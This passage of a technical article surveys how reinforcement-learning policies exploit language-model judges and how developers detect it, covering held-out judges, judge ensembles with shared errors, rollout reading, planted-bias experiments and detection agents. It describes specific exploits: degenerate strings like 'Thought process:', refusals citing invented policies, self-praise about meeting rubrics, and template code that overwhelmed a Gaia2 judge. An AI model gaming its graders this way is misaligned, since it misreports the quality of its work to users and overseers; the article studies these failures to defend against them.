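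Having the judge solve the task without seeing the policy's answer would prevent this trick. In Zhou's experiments, a judge used this way accepted about 1% of wrong answers, both before and after the policy had learned to exploit the ordinary prompt. But this method requires a final answer that a program can match exactly. Two good essays on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to read the policy's essay and evaluate it.

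### A reference answer

A held-out judge can also have information that the training judge lacks. Yue and Vance gave the same Qwen judge the reference answers, and its students still named all the former capitals they had known.

The comparison needs some care, because the judge with references used its default threshold instead of the strict one. Without references, the default threshold didn't lose any capitals either, but it accepted so many wrong answers that students never learned to abstain. The reference let the judge reject wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones it was uncertain about.

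Reference answers protect less well against responses that have no content. The judges that accepted "Thought process:" in the collapsed mathematics run had been given the correct answer. The open-ended requests in Liu's study had no single correct answer to supply.

### A classifier, or a comparison of two answers

The judge xVerify resisted exploitation in the training run by Huang and colleagues and in those by Lyu and colleagues. It is a classifier, which means it chooses between fixed labels instead of generating text.

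That evidence covers short mathematics answers checked against reference answers. Liu's direct-scoring judges also wrote no reasoning, and policies exploited every one of them, so xVerify's resistance may come more from its narrow task of comparing two short answers than from the absence of written reasoning. No study described here used a classifier as the held-out judge for open-ended writing.

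When the training judge scores one answer at a time, a held-out judge could instead compare two, but the available evidence suggests that this weakens the check. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers to conversation questions and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters then judged again. They changed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers directly, but in only 9% when scoring each separately.

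Single scores may be more stable partly because they are less sensitive. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, single scores were tied 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% for direct comparisons. A tie was the right result there, but a judge that often gives ties could also miss small but real differences.

Comparison also lets the policy gain by making the competing answer look worse, which single scoring does not. The false request in the screenshot example helped the policy in both ways, because its own answer met the invented requirements and its competitor's could not. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with single scores, so the researchers tried it only on a small scale.

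### What held-out judges still catch

Held-out judges are still worth using despite these failures. gpt-oss-120b praised the fake refusals, but it also exposed exploitation of every direct-scoring judge, including the one with rubrics, and of the reasoning judges that had not imitated it. The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also detected a medical policy exploiting GPT-4o-mini.

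Held-out judges are particularly good at catching crude exploits because judges differ widely in which empty answers they accept. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3 70B accepted most of the empty answers, while GPT-4o accepted far fewer. On questions from many subjects, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% of them.

Even closely related judges can differ in how often the same string fools them. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on only 13%. A policy that exploits one judge with such a string will probably score lower with another.

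A persuasive false answer is more dangerous because it relies on something capable judges share, such as respect for a stated policy or a user's formatting requirements. A widening gap between the judges is therefore good evidence of a problem, but continued agreement is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the trusted judge from exploitation as an open problem in the field.

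Researchers still use evaluation designs with this weakness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and graded the results with GPT-OSS-120B. Nothing suggests that those policies exploited the grader. But GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same series, so when the smaller model was the training judge, a higher score from the larger one is less convincing than it would be from an unrelated model.

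## Disagreement among several judges

A developer with several judges can try to prevent exploitation by combining their verdicts into the reward, so that the policy has to satisfy all or most of them. Alternatively, the developer can try to detect exploitation by using only one judge for the reward, having the others grade the same rollouts, and treating growing disagreement as a warning.

Disagreement among judges is a weaker sign of exploitation when the same judges also determine the reward. If an answer earns reward only when every judge accepts it, then any accepted errors that spread during training are ones the judges agree on.

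Holding extra judges out of the reward also takes fewer verdicts than including them in it. A run with 120 steps, 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question produces 30,720 rollouts, so a reward that combines five judges needs 153,600 verdicts. With a single training judge, having four held-out judges grade 200 rollouts every ten steps would add only 9,600 verdicts to the training judge's 30,720.

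### Measuring disagreement

When judges give numerical scores, the simplest measure of their disagreement is the variance of the scores for each response, averaged over many responses. The scores need a common scale, because a judge that is always two points harsher than the others adds variance without making any new mistakes.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the usual measure of disagreement is the share of rollouts on which they split. With three judges, this share gives the same information as the variance, because every split is two-to-one and has a variance of 2/9.

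A rise in either measure shows that the policy is writing more answers that the judges grade differently. It doesn't show which judge is wrong. A more specific measure compares the training judge with the rest. Suppose one training judge and two held-out judges grade 1,000 rollouts at the start of training and again later, in two different runs:

| | Both runs, start | Run A, later | Run B, later |
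|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training judge accepts | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| Only the training judge rejects | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| The two held-out judges disagree | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| All split verdicts | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The share of split verdicts rises from 10% to 20% in both runs. In run A, the whole increase comes from answers that only the training judge accepts, as would happen if the policy were exploiting weaknesses specific to that judge. In run B, every kind of split becomes more common, as might happen if the policy had started writing longer or less familiar answers that are harder to grade.

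Run A still doesn't prove exploitation, because the training judge could be the only one that accepts a new but correct way of writing the answer. Someone has to check a sample of those 150 answers to rule this out. The exploitation rate in the medical and science runs was a strict version of this measure.

A fall in disagreement is ambiguous too. Judges usually agree more as answers become clearly correct, but they also agree when an answer fools all of them.

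### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Much of the early evidence comes from reward models, not language-model judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five of them on the same data with different random seeds, then used them to train a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A much larger reward model stood in for true quality. The reward was either the mean of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

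$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Training on the lowest score from several reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, reduced exploitation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing exploitation required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which also held back real improvement.

The variance among the five scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined them. When the reward was the mean, the variance nearly tripled during training. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, it rose about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the disagreement penalty. An alarm could detect a rise like the one under the mean. Low variance under the penalty is much less informative, because training was pushing it down directly. The larger reward model showed that the penalised policy was better, which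 the variance alone could not have shown.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but during reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, they increasingly disagreed on how to rank the policy's summaries. The disagreement grew more when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

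Combining five reward models usually produced better policies than using one, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds. But policies still developed some bad habits because all five models rewarded them. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, leaving fewer chances for error.

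Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known weakness of ensembles. The members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but they can extrapolate in the same way on examples unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards such examples.

### Errors that fool every judge

If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of wrong answers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Requiring unanimity would therefore remove nearly all the errors that a single judge would accept. The judges would also disagree on 27% of wrong answers, so an alarm based on disagreement would have many cases to flag.

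Now suppose that 8% of wrong answers fool all three judges, and each judge accepts another 2% that the others reject. Each judge's false-positive rate is still 10%, but requiring all three to accept an answer now lets through 8% of wrong ones, 80 times as many as before. The judges disagree on only 6% of wrong answers, so checking for disagreement would miss the 8% that do the most damage.

Training can make this worse. In the following example, the policy writes 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. It always gets 400 right, and all three judges accept those, but its wrong answers shift towards the kind that fools everyone:

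| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted by all three | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong, accepted by all three | 48 | 450 |
| Wrong, accepted by one | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong, rejected by all three | 516 | 141 |
| Share of split verdicts | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Share of unanimous acceptances that are wrong | 11% | 53% |

Disagreement among the judges has fallen by three quarters, while accepted errors have increased more than ninefold. A developer who tracked only the split verdicts would conclude that the answers had become easier to grade.

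The correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers, and each pair accepts 3% in common, which gives a pairwise correlation of 0.22. Requiring all three judges to accept an answer would let through 3% of wrong answers if every pair shares the same 3%, but none if the three overlaps are separate sets.

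*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends directly measuring how often models that answer questions together all fail on the same question. On one mathematics collection, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share that a statistical model based on correlations predicted. The equivalent for a training run is an exact check on a sample of the answers that every judge accepts.

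### What the scores can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem in general terms. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of the response plus an error. In the simplest version of their model, the error of judge $j$ is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for every judge and $u_j$ is particular to that one. These parts are independent of one another, and the $u_j$ all have the same variance. With $J$ judges, the variance of the error in the average score is

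$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the judges' scores, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Shared error increases the error variance of the average score but doesn't affect disagreement among the judges. For three judges with no shared error and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 3$, the average score has an error variance of 1 and the disagreement is 2. If instead $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 3$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.3$, the error variance is 3.1 and the disagreement is 0.2. The second panel has about three times the error variance of the first, but a tenth of the disagreement. Adding judges reduces the effect of their separate errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

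The disagreement formula also requires the judges to be equally strict on each prompt. If one judge is harsher than the others on medical questions, a run with more medical questions will show more disagreement even though the policy hasn't changed.

No other calculation on the scores can recover the shared error (Proposition 4). If every judge scores confident answers one point higher, those answers might be one point better, or every judge might be overrating them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases. This result extends the two-worlds argument of Moya and colleagues from one judge to a panel, and it holds for any distribution of errors.

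A further result limits how far a panel can overrate the answer it selects. Suppose a model writes $K$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Leaving aside any constant leniency, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average. The result assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. With $v = 1$, the bound is about 2.4 points for 16 answers and 3.3 points for 256. Even a large panel cannot bring $v$ below the variance of the shared error.

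This bound applies to a choice among finished answers. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain controlled in the same way. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail during training, because the policy may move towards answers where the errors are larger. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a GRPO run, but Proposition 4 still applies to the scores at any checkpoint.

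The test with real models also did not include training. Five automatic judges chose among 32 answers to each grade-school math problem. Averaging all five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining them clearly did better. The model writing the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so this comparison provides little evidence about results with a more capable policy.

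Measuring the error that all the judges share requires outside information, such as scores from a stronger judge. But the stronger judge also makes mistakes, and these look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel. If it overrates an answer by a point, all the other judges seem to have underrated that answer by a point.

### How often judges share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by how the second relates to the first. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

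The nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 290 of those labels (90.9%) were right. On the other 29, every judge was wrong, so checking for disagreement would not have revealed the errors. Some of these cases may be less clear than they look, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

A common summary of such results is the effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is

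$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), five small open-weight models each judged pairs of answers with two different prompts, making ten judges in all. Their average correlation was 0.21, so they carried about as much independent information as 3.5 judges.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading commercial models in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one.

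The errors of the leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of the two datasets, however, the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% compared with 91.5%). A weaker judge can therefore be more useful in an alarm than in the reward, though its ordinary mistakes will also cause more disagreements. Developers would need to know how often it usually disagrees with the other judges at the start of the run.

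These correlations come from fixed test items, but a policy may find errors that those items do not expose, and judges sometimes share those errors too. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, both Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to most questions in every collection, so a panel of those two would not have flagged the collapse into that phrase. A third judge could have disagreed, since Lyu and colleagues found that one 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted essentially only one of their 14 degenerate patterns. Adding a judge does not always help, though, because the fake refusals later fooled GPT-4.1 as well.

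### A category lost to a jury

Judges can also share the opposite mistake of rejecting right answers, as the strict judges did with former capitals in some of the 814 training runs by Yue and Vance. On the main set of questions, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, compared with only 17% to 29% when the first judge accepted it. If one of these judges had been the training judge and the other three had served as an alarm, most of the three would usually have agreed with its wrongful rejections.

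Yue and Vance then tested a majority vote of five judges, again set to accept only 35% of answers. The vote was better than the individual judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the 750 training questions included 12 about former states that each model had answered correctly, and the vote rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. After training, the Qwen model refused 85% of the questions about former capitals that it could answer before, and the Llama model refused 95%. None of those test questions had appeared in training.

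Yue and Vance computed the jury's verdicts once, on answers from the untrained model, instead of calling five judges throughout each run. This probably made little difference, because a single judge used the same way caused the same loss as in live training. A more lenient jury rejected only two or four of the 12 answers, but the researchers did not train with it, so its effect is unknown.

The loss did not show up in accuracy or abstention rates. Models trained with the individual strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections, which abstained equally often. The judges had concentrated the refusals in particular kinds of question without making the models refuse more overall.

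In the same experiments, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers to training questions 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the student had mostly memorised rewarded wrong answers to specific training questions. An alarm that re-grades training rollouts would therefore detect this disagreement, but one that re-grades answers to a separate test set would largely miss it.

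Errors that the judges shared carried over to new questions more strongly than errors particular to one judge. For errors particular to one judge, the effect on new questions was 9% of the effect on training questions. It was 26% when Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that made random errors, a comparison that also counted shared errors. In these runs, the accepted errors most likely to affect new answers were therefore also the least likely to make the judges disagree.

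To detect wrongful rejections, Yue and Vance suggest comparing the judges' verdicts with the untrained policy's own answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the questions on which at least 31 samples agreed. About nine in ten of the agreed answers were right. The judges rejected 75% of the agreed answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of agreed answers overall, so the problem could be detected before training and without an answer key. The method would be misleading on a subject where the policy was consistently wrong.

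## Reading the rollouts

Judges that share a weakness will agree about the answers that exploit it, but a person who reads those answers may still recognise the problem, as happened with the refusals based on invented policies. A run can produce millions of rollouts, so developers need a way to choose which ones to read and then a way to measure how common a suspicious feature is.

### Choosing what to read

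High-reward rollouts are a good place to start, because training makes responses like them more common. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of all rollouts but in 10% of the top-scoring ones. A random sample of 30 rollouts would have about a 45% chance of including at least one example, compared with about 96% for a sample of 30 top-scoring ones.

Ranking by raw reward, though, fills the list with ordinary answers to easy prompts, because nearly every response to an easy prompt scores well. Ranking by advantage, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, picks out the responses that change the policy most.

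Developers can also compare answers to the same prompts from an early checkpoint and a late one. Because the prompts are the same, the differences mostly reflect what the policy has learned. For example, a polite closing sentence looks normal in any single answer, but it deserves attention if hardly any early answers have it and nearly all the late ones do.

A jump in the reward or another logged metric is a reason to read responses from before, during and after it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives this job to an AI agent. The agent reads rollouts from within 40 steps of the point where hacking emerged, along with a control set, and lists features that might distinguish them. Each entry has a name, a description, scoring instructions and the responses it was based on. The agent then merges duplicates and cuts the list to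 a fixed length, and the researchers score responses from every tenth step for each feature. This method requires knowing roughly when hacking began, so it suits a run in which another check has already found signs of hacking.

An odd response can be easier to spot when a reader sees several together. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives a language model a cluster of programming attempts and has it pick out the hacked ones. In a training run, the cluster should include some early responses, because once every late response uses the same trick, none stands out.

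### Turning a suspicion into a count

Once a reader notices a suspicious pattern, the developer has to define it precisely enough to count, measure how often it occurs throughout the run, and check whether it leads to undeserved reward.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines rollouts from policies trained on science questions from RubricHub, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One policy had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, this policy increasingly described its answers instead of doing the work. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented each part of the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from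 another policy that wrote out actual formulas.

The researchers searched the responses for mentions of the rubric and for claims about the response's own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses. It flagged only 1.7% of the responses from a policy that, before reinforcement learning, had learned from a teacher's token probabilities instead of imitating complete answers.

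A flagged answer may contain a sound derivation as well as a boast about it, so a keyword count cannot show that the flagged answers are bad. Wang and colleagues therefore had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Because they regraded only the flagged answers, the first policy's flagged answers must have lost about 0.57 points each on average.

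The search could still miss other exploits. In a separate run, the larger model wrote its training answers without an explicit instruction to maximise the score. It learned to write outlines, which earned credit without supplying the required content. An outline need not mention the rubric or contain self-praise, so developers have to keep reading rollouts after finding one pattern to count.

### Length, formatting and repetition

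With very little compute, a program can record simple features of every rollout, such as its length, number of headers, and opening and closing sentences. Su's formatting counts are one example. In the run that collapsed into "Thought process:", a list of the most common opening words would have clearly shown the problem.

These statistics can also reveal phrases nobody thought to look for. The program compares how often each short phrase occurs in early and late rollouts and lists the largest increases. Comparing high- and low-scoring responses from the same step then shows which of those phrases are associated with higher reward. A person still has to read examples, because a phrase may have become common for a good reason. For example, it may be a warning that patients need to hear.

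The Chinese company MiniMax monitored output length while training its reasoning model. Its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes a judge that scored longer outputs above better short ones. MiniMax first tried to correct this before training with more varied data, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's architecture, but the bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. The company therefore tracked whether the policy was writing longer outputs to raise its reward without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, and recalibrated the judge immediately when it detected this.

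Length alone would have been a poor warning sign in that project, because the developers deliberately raised the output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens to let the model reason for longer. Their test also needed some evidence about task success, but the report doesn't include the test's thresholds or how often it triggered. Recalibrating the judge also makes later rewards hard to compare with earlier ones. Grading a fixed set of old responses with both versions of the judge would show how much of any change in reward came from the judge.

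Wang and colleagues found a case where longer answers were harmless. Their best policies wrote longer answers than GPT-5 to the RubricHub science questions and scored higher. In the responses they inspected, the extra text included intermediate derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks. An alarm based on length alone would have flagged these policies too.

Simple string matching can miss repetition, because a looping response may vary its wording slightly each time. MiniMax's developers found this and used token probabilities instead. Once a model enters a loop, it predicts each next token with near certainty, so they stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. They did this to keep training stable and save computation, but a count of the stopped responses would also show whether loops were becoming more common.

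### Runs with a planted bias

To test whether reading can locate exploitation, researchers need runs in which they know when it began. The team behind *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* created such runs with a test environment called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to a judge. One judge grades the response against its rubric and gives a clean score. A second judge only looks for a chosen feature, and the reward is

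$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers could therefore watch the biased reward and the clean score side by side.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for both judges. The prompts came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. On each collection, they tested four biases separately: particular words, a warm tone, a rigid three-part format and self-praise.

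The researchers defined onset using two measurements. The first is the gap between the biased and clean scores, averaged over responses, which equals the bonus $\alpha$ times the share of responses that receive it. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses receive the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses in which a text-matching program finds the feature. The researchers averaged both measurements over five steps and looked for the earliest step at which both reached their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and took the most frequent result as the onset. The earliest and latest results gave an interval around it.

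The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
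| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy did not learn to exploit a warm tone on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover in time.

Exploitation made the policy worse at following instructions. On a separate test, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bias. But the exploiting policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the wrong policy.

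#### Why some features spread sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers, defined as those with a clean score above 0.5, during the first 60 steps. If 30% of good answers contain a phrase and 20% of the others do, the odds are 0.30/0.70 and 0.20/0.80, and their ratio is 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers than in the others.

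On both collections, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. The reward may explain why. If answers with a feature have an average clean score of 0.6 and answers without it average 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 widens the feature's lead from 0.1 to 0.6. Training would have slightly favoured the feature even without the bonus. If answers with the feature average only 0.3, the bonus must first make up a deficit of 0.2, which leaves a lead of 0.3, so the feature still spreads, but more slowly.

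The earliest exploits, however, were roughly neutral, with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09. The clearest contrast is with self-praise, which mostly accompanied weaker answers and took more than 450 steps to reach onset. Six runs also aren't enough to separate this explanation from others, such as how common each feature was at the start. *SimHack* (2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, found that onset depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the policy's initial tendency to hack. CHERRL's onsets come from one main run per setting, so their exact order could change with another random seed.

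The onset also came earlier when the bonus was larger. For the particular words on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. For the rigid format on VerInstruct, the onset moved from step 316 to step 262, but the format reached 20% of responses at about step 170 whatever the bonus. Much of the shift on VerInstruct may therefore come from how onset is defined, because a larger bonus turns the same share of responses into a larger score gap.

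Exploits seemed to grow faster after onset when the policy could produce them more easily. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B supplied the particular words every time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the rigid format only 66% of the time. The format run was the only one without a rapid surge in the first 100 steps after onset.

### Finding the onset in the logs

The researchers then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for examining a training log. It received the prompts, responses, rubrics, step numbers and biased reward, but not the clean score, the separate bonus or the reference onset. The agent could read rollouts, count words, run its own Python programs and keep a list of hypotheses. Its report had to name an onset step and give evidence for it.

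They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models and working from the same logs. A simpler monitor judged one step at a time. It looked at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, with their reasoning but without their scores, and had no tools. In the table, the errors are sums over the runs in which a detector reported exploitation:

| Detector | Steps from the reference onset | Steps outside the interval | Runs missed |
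|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| One step at a time | 217 | 172 | 3 |

The best agent's errors totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the rigid-format run. Exploitation grew so gradually in that run that the interval is 142 steps wide, and the agent's answer, step 383, falls inside it.

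The same Qwen model did better as the detection agent than in Claude Code, so the model alone does not explain the result. But only the detection agent had ready-made tests for common kinds of shortcut, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from those tests and how much from the agent's search method.

Some of the general agents mistook surface changes for exploitation. On HealthBench with the self-praise bias, Claude Code with Haiku attributed the exploitation to growing response length and placed the onset at step 158, 302 steps too early. In the rigid-format run, Claude Code with Opus attributed it to markdown formatting and placed the onset 180 steps too early. Both runs contained exploitation, so these do not appear as false alarms in the table, but a developer who stopped training at those steps would have acted on the wrong evidence.

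#### Why comparison over time matters

The monitor that judged one step at a time missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly invitation to ask more questions is normal in health advice, and three examples give little idea of how common it has become. If 20% of responses contain a shortcut, a sample of three has a 51% chance of containing none. Giving such a monitor the rewards increased its error in the two VerInstruct runs with self-praise and particular words, from 146 to 188 steps and from 53 to 74 steps.

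In its successful searches, the detection agent compared many points in the run. In one search for the particular words on HealthBench, the agent sampled early, middle and late responses and noticed the closing phrase "feel free". It measured how often the phrase appeared, found where its use rose, and examined that part of the run closely before reporting step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly.

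Comparing only the beginning and end of a run can reveal exploitation but not when it started. In one trial on VerInstruct with particular words, an agent using another Qwen model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly identified the exploit but reported its onset as step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. Limiting the number of tool calls also led agents to report steps near the end of several runs, after the shortcut had become obvious.

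The researchers recommend the same kind of search to people:

1. Read responses until you have a candidate shortcut.
2. Measure how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Find the region where it rises, and read more closely there.
4. Report the low level before the rise, the rise itself and evidence that the behaviour continued to earn reward.

A program that can recognise the shortcut can count its uses at every step. If a person has to judge each response, they can save a lot of reading by sampling at wide intervals, then repeatedly halving the interval where use of the shortcut rises. Checking a 600-step run every 50 steps takes 13 samples, and three more narrow the rise to about six steps.

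The count should use a random sample of responses, even if the shortcut was first found in the top-scoring ones. CHERRL examined high-scoring outputs with their position in the run hidden. In four of the six runs, it found at least a weak form of the target behaviour in 90% to 100% of the outputs from before the onset. Selecting for high scores would partly explain this, because the bonus raises the score of any response with the feature. The reference onset therefore marks the start of stable exploitation, not the first appearance of the behaviour.

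A detection agent can correctly identify when an exploit began and still misidentify the exploit. The agent with the larger Qwen model placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step, but it labelled the exploit a formatting template. A developer who responded by changing how the judge treats formatting would have left the judge vulnerable to self-praise.

#### What the test leaves open

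Every run in the detection test contained exploitation, so the results give no false-alarm rate. A detector that always reported some onset would have had no misses. The two runs in which the policy did not exploit the bias would have been a natural test for false alarms, but the researchers did not try the detectors on them. The detection agent can finish without raising an alarm, but it is unknown how often it would do so on a run without exploitation.

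The agent also had the complete logs, so it could look at step 600 to learn what the exploit was and then search backwards for its start. A developer at step 100 of a training run has no later rollouts to consult. The summed error of 120 steps therefore measures how well the agent can locate an exploit's start after the run, not how soon it would warn a developer during training.

All six runs used the same 4-billion-parameter policy with one planted bias at a time, and most of the biases left repeated words or structures in the text. A natural judge may have several weaknesses at once, and an exploit such as a false but plausible medical claim need not repeat any wording. The clean score also came from a language model. In a check of 24 sampled steps, it differed from the scores of two of the study's authors by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. This error doesn't affect the score gap,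 because the clean score cancels out, but it makes claims about how far true quality fell somewhat less certain.

### Exploits in developers' own runs

Some documented exploits arose without anyone planting them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on models that process images and text, describes pilot experiments with a poorly designed judge. After more than 500 iterations, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave such answers high rewards. A person reading them would see immediately that neither gives a specific number, but length and formatting statistics might look normal. The developers recommend testing the reward system in each subject on the kinds of answers the policy produces there, and refining it when it fails.

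In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit by an agent that acts instead of just answering questions. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents work in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Its checker compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence, using rules for exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge for flexible ones, such as the wording of a message.

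The researchers used this checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. The agent can look up any amount of information in these tasks, but the only action that counts is its final message to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the judge assesses that message. The agent began putting code-like strings into its messages, and the strings grew more complex as training continued. They overwhelmed the judge, which accepted messages that didn't answer the question.

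In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. Its stated reasoning was an ordinary remark that it had the calendar events and could now count them. The message began plausibly too, but then turned into a long series of nested conditions in template code and never gave a usable answer. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the exploit. Counting messages that contained template brackets would have been an easy way to track it, since users asking about their calendars have no use for them.

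Froger and colleagues repaired the checker by adding a second judgment about style, which applies to every task regardless of the right answer. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they don't say how many runs they tried or how they looked for new exploits.

They also tested the checker on 450 hand-labelled attempts. It agreed with the human labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged all the actions and criteria in a single prompt agreed on 72%, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. The attempts came from running agents built on various models through the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the checker.

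## What each check caught, missed and cost

No single check exposed the exploitation in every documented run. The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Run | Training judge | Check used | How exploitation showed | What the check missed |
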